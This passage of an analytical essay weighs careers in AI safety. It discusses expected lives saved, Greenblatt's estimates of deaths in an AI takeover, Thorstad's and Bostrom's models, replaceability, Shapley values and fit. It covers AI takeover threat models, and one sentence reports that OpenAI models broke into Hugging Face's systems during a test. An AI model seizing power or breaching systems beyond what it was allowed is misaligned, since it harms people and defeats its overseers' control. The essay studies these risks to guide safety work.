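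These ratios are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. In the three-part test, neglectedness is 0.09 percent for a field of 1,100 and 0.03 percent for a field of 3,000, whether ten thousand people are building AI or half a million. The number of builders still matters, because more of them may bring dangerous systems sooner. Some builders also make models more reliable because customers demand it, and if that work reduces the risk, the problem is less neglected than any count of safety staff suggests.

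A small field may also be big enough. A country could have 500 construction workers for every bridge inspector and still inspect all its bridges. McAleese compares AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers (a number he got from ChatGPT). He thinks such projects show that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people on AI risk would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to err on the side of a larger field if the extra people would have useful work to do, but we can't learn that from a headcount.

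## Why would the prospect of mass deaths make this work urgent?

The usual case for working on AI risk ahead of other problems starts from the number of people who might die. It has five premises:

1. AI could kill people on a vast scale.
2. The probability of that is more than negligible.
3. People can lower the probability by working on it.
4. Few people are trying.
5. The opportunity to lower it may end soon.

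The first three premises are about importance. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people who might die multiplied by the reduction in probability that effort achieves. The size of the probability matters mainly because it limits that reduction. For example, nobody can take a whole percentage point off a risk of half a point. The small number of people trying raises the likely value of one more. But someone could accept all of this and reasonably decide to start in 2040, because only the fifth premise gives a reason to start now.

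Even people who think the stakes are enormous sometimes consider waiting. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) argue that the most important thing about many of our choices is their effect on the far future. One option they list is to put money in a fund and let it grow, along with knowledge of what works, until a good opportunity comes along. Their example of such an opportunity is the period before advanced AI is widely deployed, which may well be now.

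Suppose a research programme needs five years to produce a safety method, and the method would take one percentage point off the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. (Apart from the population, the numbers are invented.) If the method is ready in time, it saves 80 million lives in expectation. Starting in January 2027 would make it ready at the start of 2032, and starting four years later would make it ready at the start of 2036. The delay matters only if AGI arrives between those two dates, because the method would be too late either way if AGI came earlier and ready either way if AGI came later. If the chance of AGI arriving in that period is 20 percent, the delay loses 16 million lives in expectation, and if it is 1 percent, the delay loses 800,000. Two people who agree about the stakes can therefore still differ by a factor of twenty about how many lives the delay would lose.

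### From the average to the next person

Someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know how much further the risk would fall with 1,001 workers instead of 1,000, which is about the number that 80,000 Hours gives for alignment and control. Dividing the 80 million lives among those 1,000 workers gives an average of 80,000 lives saved per worker, but that average doesn't measure the effect of adding one more.

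On the doubling model, each doubling of the field saves about 8 million lives, and growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings. One more person is then about a seven-hundredth of the next doubling, so she saves about 11,600 lives, a seventh of the average of 80,000 per person. Under other assumptions, she might add nothing because nobody has a useful project for her, or far more than 80,000 because a team needs one more engineer to run a crucial experiment.

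### If takeover leaves survivors

The example also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, but an AI takeover might not. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people now alive would die in expectation if AIs seized power against their developers' intentions, and that extinction would be about 25 percent likely. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then save 40 million lives in expectation. That is an average of 40,000 per worker, though the next worker would save about 5,800.

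Greenblatt thinks AIs with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industry on a scale that might boil the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and take up less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, so even a very slight motive could be enough. He thinks it perhaps 85 percent likely that the AIs would have one, either because they care a little about people or because somebody else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. After allowing for AIs that are too impatient, too careless or too busy competing with each other to act on the motive, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at 15 percent. Killing during the takeover itself, and AIs that actively want people dead, bring the total chance of extinction to about 25 percent. In the remaining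 cases about 35 percent of people die on average, which accounts for about half of the expected deaths.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and a lot depends on the 85 percent. One reader replied that he would give 10 to 15 percent at most. If that reader is right, industrial expansion alone would probably kill nearly everyone in most takeovers. John Clark Levin objects instead to the middle of the range, expecting either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back and would not only die incidentally as the factories spread.

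Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements of this kind should change what anyone does, and the arithmetic supports him. If takeover kills 25 percent of people in expectation, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 20 million lives. If it kills 90 percent, the same cut saves 72 million. Few people would change careers to save 72 million lives but not to save 20 million.

### Counting only people now alive

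The argument so far has not relied on future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also leave them out. They work out how much the US government should spend on prevention, using the methods that its agencies already apply to road safety. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe this decade that kills 5 billion people or more.

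Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade and discount it at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. This exceeds the cost of the measures, even though the calculation excludes benefits to people in other countries. The calculation also counts only catastrophes prevented this decade, so work that takes effect later adds nothing to the total.

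The whole package could pass the test even if the AI money achieved nothing, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. But the $10 billion is easy to justify. At the same prices, it would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

### Counting future generations

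The numbers are far larger if we also count people who might live in the future. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected 100 trillion future people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a trillion lives, or 12,500 times the 80 million in the earlier example. Greaves and colleagues' own example assumes a much smaller reduction. If £1 billion of grants lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percent, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. The same donation would save about four lives if it went to the best near-term ways of helping people.

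The three philosophers accept that, for many actions, nobody can predict the effects so far ahead. But they argue that some outcomes would be lasting. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. The ball could go anywhere while it is on the grass, but once it falls into a hole it stays there. Extinction is one such hole. Control by AIs with bad values might be another, because software can copy itself from machine to machine indefinitely. That should worry even someone who sees nothing bad in future people never existing, since the people who did exist would live under those AIs.

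On this view, the number of people a takeover kills matters much less. A takeover that killed no one but left AIs in permanent control might still destroy most of the value that extinction would destroy.

Shulman and Thornley think the long-term argument has implications too extreme for it to be a basis for policy, although Thornley also helped write the case for it. A government that gave full weight to trillions of future lives would have reason to cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose most citizens' support. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, and that voters could accept it. A person choosing a career doesn't need voters' permission, so the objection applies more to public policy than to private decisions.

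### When a higher risk makes the work worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the moral assumptions of the long-term case but disputes its arithmetic. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, which is five centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 percent and 1,000 centuries' worth if it is 0.1 percent.

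Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

and the level of risk cancels out. Halving a risk of 20 percent is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2 percent, and even abolishing this century's risk is worth only one extra century. The more danger you think humanity is in, the more there is to prevent, but also the less future there is to save, because a later catastrophe will probably destroy whatever survives this one.

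Reducing a risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 2 percent risk is worth half a century, but taking one point off a 20 percent risk is worth only a twentieth of a century. With ten billion people per century, that is 500 million lives, compared with the trillion that follows from the figures of Greaves and colleagues.

The best way for a pessimist to restore the larger numbers is to suppose that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century while the danger lasts, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. Thorstad's formula then gives these values, measured in centuries of human life:

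| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 | 3 |

The work has enormous long-term value only if the danger passes quickly and the world is extremely safe afterwards. Thorstad thinks this probably won't happen. But people who worry about AI have a particular reason to expect it, because a superintelligence that did what people intended could protect them from other dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects it to help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, for example. This answer is coherent, but it makes the long-term case depend on a forecast about a technology that nobody has built.

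A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, concludes that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so. His result does not affect the argument based on people now alive. Reducing the risk that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 80 million of them in expectation, however dangerous later centuries turn out to be.

### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

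The existential risk from AI is not that small on most of the published estimates that Shulman and Thornley collect. Ord puts it at 10 percent over the next century, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts it above 10 percent before 2070. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 5 percent to human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. On these estimates, the case for urgency doesn't rely on multiplying a small probability by a gigantic number, which many people distrust because a large enough number can justify almost anything.

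In the example of the 1,000 workers, however, one person can reduce the risk only slightly. Each worker's average share of the reduction is a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everybody. The next worker would add a chance of about 1 in 700,000, so she will almost certainly save nobody.

Governments often act on small probabilities. Agencies often value safety rules by estimating what people would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. But a rule that removes that risk for each of 330 million people will fairly reliably save about 33,000 of them, whereas an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. It makes more sense to compare the rule with the whole field, which in the example has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone. Someone might be glad to belong to a group with those odds, even if her own share of them seems absurdly small, but a person who wants to be fairly sure of helping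 at least one person should probably do something else.

Another objection is that the probabilities are made up, since AI has never killed billions of people and there is no frequency to measure. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to get around this by collecting reference classes, sets of past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way, though he admits that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, and that it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

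That answer is good on the size of the risk but weaker on how far effort can lower it. Their figure of 0.1 points is a judgement they say they lack the space to defend fully, and the one-point cut in the example of the 1,000 workers is an assumption. If the workers actually cut the risk by a hundredth of a point, the average falls from 80,000 lives saved per worker to 800, which would still be a remarkable career. But if their research speeds up dangerous AI more than it makes AI safer, the number is negative. Doubt about whether the work helps or harms is therefore a more serious problem for the argument than doubt about how much it helps.

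### If society changes slowly

The fifth premise, that time may be short, also has critics. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain leads from better AI to effects on society, and that the benefits and risks come when people deploy it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. If they are right, a dangerous capability could exist in a laboratory for years before it caused a disaster, and people would have many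 chances to notice and fix problems.

AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, which fits this view. This is less reassuring about takeover, because an AI trying to seize power would not wait for hospitals and ministries to adopt it. For instance, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during a test.

Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform of institutions. They consider alignment only one part of what is needed, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. One example is monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, which Shulman and Thornley recommend. It would help whether an engineered virus came from a terrorist, a government or an AI. Somebody persuaded by Kapoor and colleagues might therefore feel just as much urgency but choose different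 work, such as improving resilience.

### When delay also costs lives

Bostrom raises a problem for anyone who hopes to save lives by slowing AI down. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. (People would live about 1,400 years on average if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.) Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

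(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom goes on to allow for waiting while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times in the basic model:

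| Risk if launched now | Research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The model compares the benefit of another year of research with the ordinary deaths during that year. Each person in it has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so waiting is worthwhile only while another year of research lowers the risk from AI by roughly two percentage points.

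A constant death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of 8 billion people. The 2.5 percent rate gives the right life expectancy, but it places too many deaths in the early years, when most people now alive are young enough to wait a while. Using 0.8 percent instead raises the best wait, for a 20 percent risk and the slower research, from eight months to about eleven years. This overcorrects, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it suggests that the shortest waits in the table are far too short.

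The model also includes only effects on people now alive, and Bostrom warns that it leaves out other important factors. For example, people may care about later generations, which would make them more cautious. In a 2003 paper he showed that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. On this long-term argument, using figures from Greaves and colleagues, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 16,000 years at 62 million deaths a year, a sacrifice the present generation would never accept.

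Whichever death rate is right, the model makes safety research look more urgent. With a starting risk of 50 percent and Bostrom's original death rate, research that removes 50 percent of the remaining risk a year instead of 10 percent shortens the best wait by more than five years and lowers the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 3 percent. The case for campaigning to slow AI down is harder to make under the model, because campaigners have to show that the delay would reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

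Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully, perhaps for months or a few years. If he is right, an hour of research during the pause could achieve much more than an hour now. But the researchers would need to be trained before the pause began, and somebody would need the power to call it. A company acting alone could pause only until its competitors caught up, and Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. A longer pause would require an agreement among companies or governments, and negotiations would probably have to start well before the agreement was needed.

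## How much difference does one person make, and who should take which job?

The estimate that the 1,001st worker would save about 11,600 lives in expectation assumed that she made the field one person larger. Accepting a job offer doesn't always do that, because an employer with money for one researcher may hire somebody else if she refuses. Her counterfactual impact therefore depends partly on who that person would be and what that person would do if she took the job.

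### If someone else would take the job

Suppose A would do 100 units of good in a job, and B, the runner-up, would do 85. Whoever doesn't take the job does other work, worth 40 units if it's A and 60 if it's B.

| | A's work | B's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the job | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| B takes the job | 40 | 85 | 125 |

If A accepts the job, she adds 35. Her work there is worth 15 more than B's would be, and B can do other work worth 60, but A gives up other work worth 40, so the total is 15 + 60 − 40 = 35. The full 100 is too high because B would do most of the job without her, and the 15 alone leaves out the work that each of them would do elsewhere.

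A probably knows very little about B's other work, which matters as much as anything in the table. If that work were worth only 10, the total would be 110 if A took the job and 125 if she declined, so she ought to turn it down even though she is better at it than B. The two totals are equal when B's other work is worth 25. If the employer would rather leave the post empty than hire B, then B does the other work whatever A decides, and A adds 60 by accepting.

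B will also choose that other work according to B's own priorities. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that somebody who takes a competitive job may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people she displaces. If A thinks B's other work is half as valuable as B thinks it is, she should count it as 30 rather than 60, and her acceptance adds only 5. B's other work may also be a job that C would otherwise have taken. B then displaces C, who displaces D, and the 60 should be the net effect of the whole chain, which nobody can trace very far.

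### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

Replaceability was one of 80,000 Hours' key ideas when it started. Its example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the post otherwise, so the first surgeon saves fewer than 100 additional lives by taking it.

Benjamin Todd retreated from this argument in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He still thought the argument was good, but said it shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, while people had taken it to show that the impact is close to zero. Even if the true impact is half the apparent one, half of a large benefit or harm is still large. (Todd added that it's wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it anyway, which is also relevant to jobs at AI companies.) He admitted that 80,000 Hours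 had sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and had used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. He worried that this had put people off working at good organisations, including his own, and apologised.

Todd suggested asking instead whether the job builds useful skills and connections, whether the organisation does valuable work, and whether you suit the position. These questions are easier to answer, but the last one reintroduces replaceability, because if you suit a job unusually well, your replacement would be worse at it.

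80,000 Hours was arguing by 2019 that fierce competition for a job can make the winner harder to replace. Its *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates pools of applicants. If ability has a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as more people apply, and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability has a log-normal distribution, like income, with a few people far above the rest, the gap grows as long as somebody at the 84th percentile is more than about one and a half times as good as the median applicant.

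The table uses a wider spread, in which the 84th-percentile applicant is 2.7 times as good as the median. The typical values are multiples of the median applicant's value.

| Applicants | Best | Second best | Gap | Second best as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 58% |
| 100 | 12.3 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 6.4 | 75% |

So the absolute gap between the top applicant and the runner-up grows, even though the proportional gap shrinks. A needs the absolute gap because she has to weigh it against the other work she would give up.

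The result applies to the winner of a single post. One organisation that was hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had plenty of similar candidates and struggled to choose among them. With ten posts to fill, the relevant gap is between the tenth and eleventh applicants, which in the log-normal model is a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Real applicants may also vary less than those in the model, since people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply and the most able are looking for something more senior. Employers misjudge people too, and the gaps shrank when the modeller added random errors to the employer's assessments.

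80,000 Hours now reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that only a few have what the employer wants and those few tend to get several offers. So it thinks there is often a significant gap between an employer's first and second choices. That is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from employers, and those who hire their first choice never see how the second would have done.

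### When two people claim the same 100

Adding up people's counterfactual impacts can also overstate what they achieve together. Suppose a project worth 100 needs both a researcher and a manager to succeed. Without either one, the world loses the full 100, so each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 100. A funder who adds up their claims will think she has bought 200.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the 100 between them. Imagine the participants arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever the total rises by on arrival. Then average over every possible order. If the researcher arrives first she adds nothing, and the manager then adds 100. If the manager arrives first, the researcher adds 100. The average is 50 each. In general, with n participants, where v(S) is what a group S would achieve by itself, the Shapley value of person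 i is

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to S. The values add up to the total, and people who contribute equally get equal credit.

Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that altruists should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but together they do 20 units of good instead of 15. Maximising Shapley value leads to the better outcome here, since Alice's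 share of P is 7.5 and her share of Q is 10.

Sempere also applies the method to cases where counterfactuals give nobody any credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done it without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If a post worth 100 has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, the employer who created the post gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two who aren't hired.

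One reply is that the claims can exceed the total without anything being wrong. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate won by two judges' votes to one. The winner and the two judges who voted for them are each counterfactually responsible for the win, and their three claims don't have to add up to one victory.

Alice and Bob are also less certain to make this mistake than Sempere suggests. If Bob gives to R, Alice's money would be wasted on P because P would be only half-funded, so by counterfactual reasoning she should fund Q. Both arrangements are stable, so two people who consider only their own choices can get stuck in the worse one. The obvious solution is for them to talk to each other.

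Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued against the related idea that each person should count an equal share of the total. In his first rescue, four people must stand on a platform to save 100 miners. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person will take your place if you go elsewhere to save ten people alone. In the second rescue, there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, answers that Shapley values handle both cases if you include what each person could do alone. The last two rows follow from his set-up.

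| | First rescue: join | First rescue: go elsewhere | Second rescue: join | Second rescue: go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in total | 100 | 110 | 100 | 50 |
| Your equal share | 25 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Your Shapley value | 26 | 28 | 62.5 | 50 |

In both cases, someone who maximises her Shapley value chooses correctly and someone who maximises her equal share does not. But calculating a Shapley value requires knowing the total for each option, and someone who knows the totals can pick the larger one without dividing the credit.

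Sempere quotes an objection from Toby Ord about people who have already committed. Suppose Bob has paid his $1,000 to P. Alice can then complete P and add 15 units, or fund Q and add 10. If she simply compares her shares of the value, 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, she will choose Q and the world will be worse off. Ord suggests treating Bob's decision as fixed and using Shapley values only among people who are still deciding. Sempere replies that anyone who follows this rule is easy to exploit, because Bob can commit early to his favourite charity to get Alice to fund it too. This is a real danger between two large funders who meet every year, but much less of one for an engineer choosing a job, because most of her rivals do not know who she is.

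Sempere became less enthusiastic about Shapley values, and his second essay lists things they get wrong. Someone who hears of a project and phones a friend, who then does all the work, gets as much credit as someone who does half the work. Splitting an organisation also raises its credit. If one group pulls 30 drowning puppies from a pond and another dries them, each group gets credit for 15. If the second group then splits off its towel department as a separate group, all three get credit for 10, so the two drying groups have 20 between them.

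*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes too far in calling the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Using the Shapley value is a sensible way for a funder to avoid paying twice for one result, but a person deciding what to do next should compare what the world would look like under each of her options, and talk to the others involved if the outcome depends on them.

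### Who gives up least

Suppose Ana and Ben are filling one research post and one policy post. The scores are the good that each would do.

| | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and each of them is better at research than at policy. If Ana does research and Ben does policy, the total is 12, and if they swap, it is 14. Ana gives up 2 by doing policy instead of research, while Ben would give up 4, so Ana has a comparative advantage in policy and Ben has one in research.

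This result assumes there is only one post of each kind. If the research team could take both people, and both would be equally useful there, together they would produce 16. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point with another example, and concludes that comparative advantage matters mainly when a group coordinates to fill a limited number of places. Otherwise, people should do whatever has the most impact at the margin.

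In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or to earn money elsewhere and donate to it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive. Few such comparisons are easier, because the two knew each other well and were considering the same two roles.

Even then, the scores are guesses. If Ana's true score in policy is 5 rather than 8, the recommended assignment produces 11 and the other produces 12. The recommended assignment also requires Ben to cooperate. If he will take the policy job whatever Ana does, and the office has no use for a second person, she should do research.

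Minimum standards can reverse the answer as well. A legislator may stop listening to an adviser who is only fairly good, and the advice then has no effect. If only a score of 9 or more is useful in policy, Ana's 8 produces nothing there. Sending her into policy and Ben into research then produces a total of 6, while Ana alone in research produces 10.

People also learn. Suppose Ben could raise his policy score from 2 to 7 with two years' practice. Ana and Ben would together produce 12 a year while he learned and 17 a year afterwards, compared with 14 a year under the original assignment. Over three years the original assignment produces slightly more, 42 to 41, but over five years training Ben produces more, 75 to 70.

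In a field with hundreds of posts, Ana can't assume that Ben will fill whichever one she leaves. She needs to know how she compares with the people who are just good enough to get each job, but most people can't see who those are. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes the common mistake of comparing yourself with your friends instead. Someone whose friends are all brilliant at starting organisations may decide to leave it to them, even though she is better at it than nearly everyone else in the field.

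*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* concludes that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them, because two friends are rarely the only candidates for the same two jobs. 80,000 Hours is more favourable to the theory, but its practical advice is similar. It suggests first ranking jobs by how much good you would do in each, ignoring everybody else, then changing the ranking if you find evidence about other people. That order seems right, since evidence about yourself is much easier to get.

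### Crowding and personal fit

The doubling model shows how to combine a person's abilities with the number of people already in each line of work. It assumes that n people working on something achieve k × ln(n), where k measures how important the work is, so the next person adds about k/n.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 240 people work on one line of research with k = 2 and 60 work on another with k = 1. The next person adds 2/240, or 0.0083, in the first line and 1/60, or 0.0167, in the second, so a typical newcomer does twice as much good in the second line, even though it is less important. Someone who is twice as productive in the first line as in the second does equal good in either, and someone with a larger advantage than that does more good in the first.

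If all 300 people are equally good at both, the best split is 200 and 100, in proportion to k. Moving 40 people across achieves this split, but each move helps less than the one before, and the last few add almost nothing. The total gain is less than half of what it would be if every move helped as much as the first.

All this assumes that the newcomer increases the number of people in the line of work she joins. If employers there have a fixed number of posts, she takes one that somebody else would have had, and she again has to compare herself with the runner-up.

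### How much people differ

If people in the same job produce very different amounts, the gap between A and B could be far larger than 15. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of the evidence by Todd and the researcher Max Daniel, finds that the size of these differences varies enormously by field.

| Group | Measure | Share produced or received by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
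| Companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Market value | More than 80% |
| World population in 2005 | Income | 21% |
| Scientists with long careers | Citations | About 7% |
| Scientists with long careers | Papers written | 4.0% |
| Moderately complex jobs, such as cook | Output | 3.7% |

The most prolific scientists stand out from their colleagues hardly more than the best cooks do. The gap is wider for citations, which depend on both how much work a scientist produces and how many other people use it. Several readers objected in the discussion of *How much does performance differ between people* that markets turn small differences in skill into huge differences in reward. Hardly anyone buys the tenth-best economics textbook, though its author may be almost as good as the best textbook's, but a landscaping company doesn't need the world's best landscaper.

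It isn't clear how much more valuable the best AI safety researcher is than the second-best. Anyone can copy a good method for detecting deception in AI models, so the best method might do most of the good, as with textbooks. But if a slightly worse method would have caught the same deception, the second-best researcher is nearly as valuable as the best, even if the best is cited far more often.

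Someone choosing a job, or choosing whom to hire, needs to know who will do well in the future, but the table describes only the past. Lottery winnings differ enormously between people, yet nobody can predict who will win. Daniel and Todd find the clearest evidence of predictability in science, where past citations predict later citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later achievement in mathematics. In other fields, measures such as general mental ability correlate with performance, but the correlations don't show whether the people who look best in advance will be slightly better than the rest or many times better. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can spread widely. They call this debatable, and the review made them slightly less confident of it.

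A reader in the same discussion cited a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55 percent succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest rating did. Another reader noticed that the assessors could pick out the top 2 percent but could barely distinguish among the next 18 percent. If hiring is similar, employers can tell strong candidates from hopeless ones much more reliably than they can rank the finalists.

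80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that in fields like research, moving to a path where you would be at the 90th or 95th percentile instead of the 80th could multiply your expected output several times. The citation figures support a smaller gain. If citations follow a log-normal distribution in which the top 1 percent of scientists receive 7 percent of them, a scientist at the 95th percentile gets about twice as many as one at the 80th, and a scientist at the 90th gets about one and a half times as many. Even those ratios assume that people know in advance where they will rank. A doubling is still a very good reason to change jobs, but a difference in how useful the two jobs are could easily outweigh it.

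### What one person can find out

The engineer with three job offers can't fill in A's table precisely, but each employer knows some of the numbers. 80,000 Hours recommends asking hiring managers how much she would achieve in the role, how much the other candidates would achieve, and what those candidates will do if they don't get it. She should also ask what the employer will do if she says no, because her counterfactual impact is very different if the employer would drop the project than if it would quickly hire someone else. The friend with money for a training programme may have nobody else in mind, so if she refuses, the programme might never start.

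Employers want a candidate to accept, so she should trust what they have done more than what they tell her. A team that left the same post empty for eight months after its last search probably does have trouble replacing people.

80,000 Hours also suggests asking the employer how large a yearly donation it would value as much as her work. Suppose the research team names $300,000 for her and $220,000 for the runner-up. Hiring her instead of the runner-up is then worth $80,000 a year to the team, though people easily forget to subtract the second number when they hear the first. Comparing such figures across employers is harder. A rich organisation with few good candidates will name a high figure partly because more money is of little use to it, and a poor one may name a low figure for somebody it badly needs.

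She should then lower her estimate of the gap between A and B, because the candidate who looks best in a hiring round has usually had some luck. If half of the apparent gap is luck, B would do the job at 92.5, and A's acceptance adds 27.5 rather than 35.

Her own fit is easier to test. Applying for a job is one test that takes little effort, although the odds of success depend heavily on the competition. If ability is normally distributed, someone two standard deviations above the average has an 81 percent chance of being the best of ten applicants but a 10 percent chance of being the best of 100. 80,000 Hours still encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, because many underestimate themselves, selection is partly random, and the benefit of getting the job usually outweighs the effort of applying many times over. Its own hiring process includes trials that take days of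 everyone's time, which limits how many candidates it can consider.

Suppose the engineer is sure she would achieve 80 a year running the training programme. In research she thinks she is equally likely to achieve 100 or 40, an average of 70. Without more information, she should run the programme. A week's trial project that showed for certain how much she would achieve in research would raise her expected achievement to 90, since she would choose research only if the trial showed 100. If the trial were right only three times in four, her expected achievement would be 82.5, which would still justify spending the week.

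Finding out whether someone suits a job can take years. *The career and the community* (2019) argues that a student can't sensibly gamble on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank, but that after a couple of years on that path she should have a much clearer idea of whether she has a chance, and can try another field if she doesn't. If the engineer spent two years finding out whether she suited research, she would expect to achieve 10 a year less during that time than by running the programme. Over a ten-year career she would still average 86 a year, more than the programme's 80. If her work could matter for only three years, she would average about 77 and should run the programme from the start.

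## Should the next person go into technical research or into governance and advocacy?

The engineer can learn from a trial project whether she suits research, but not whether she is needed more there than in a job with a legislator. Many leaders in the field think governance and advocacy need extra help more than technical research does. The best evidence of this is a survey taken before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for the field's leaders.

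### What the field's leaders think

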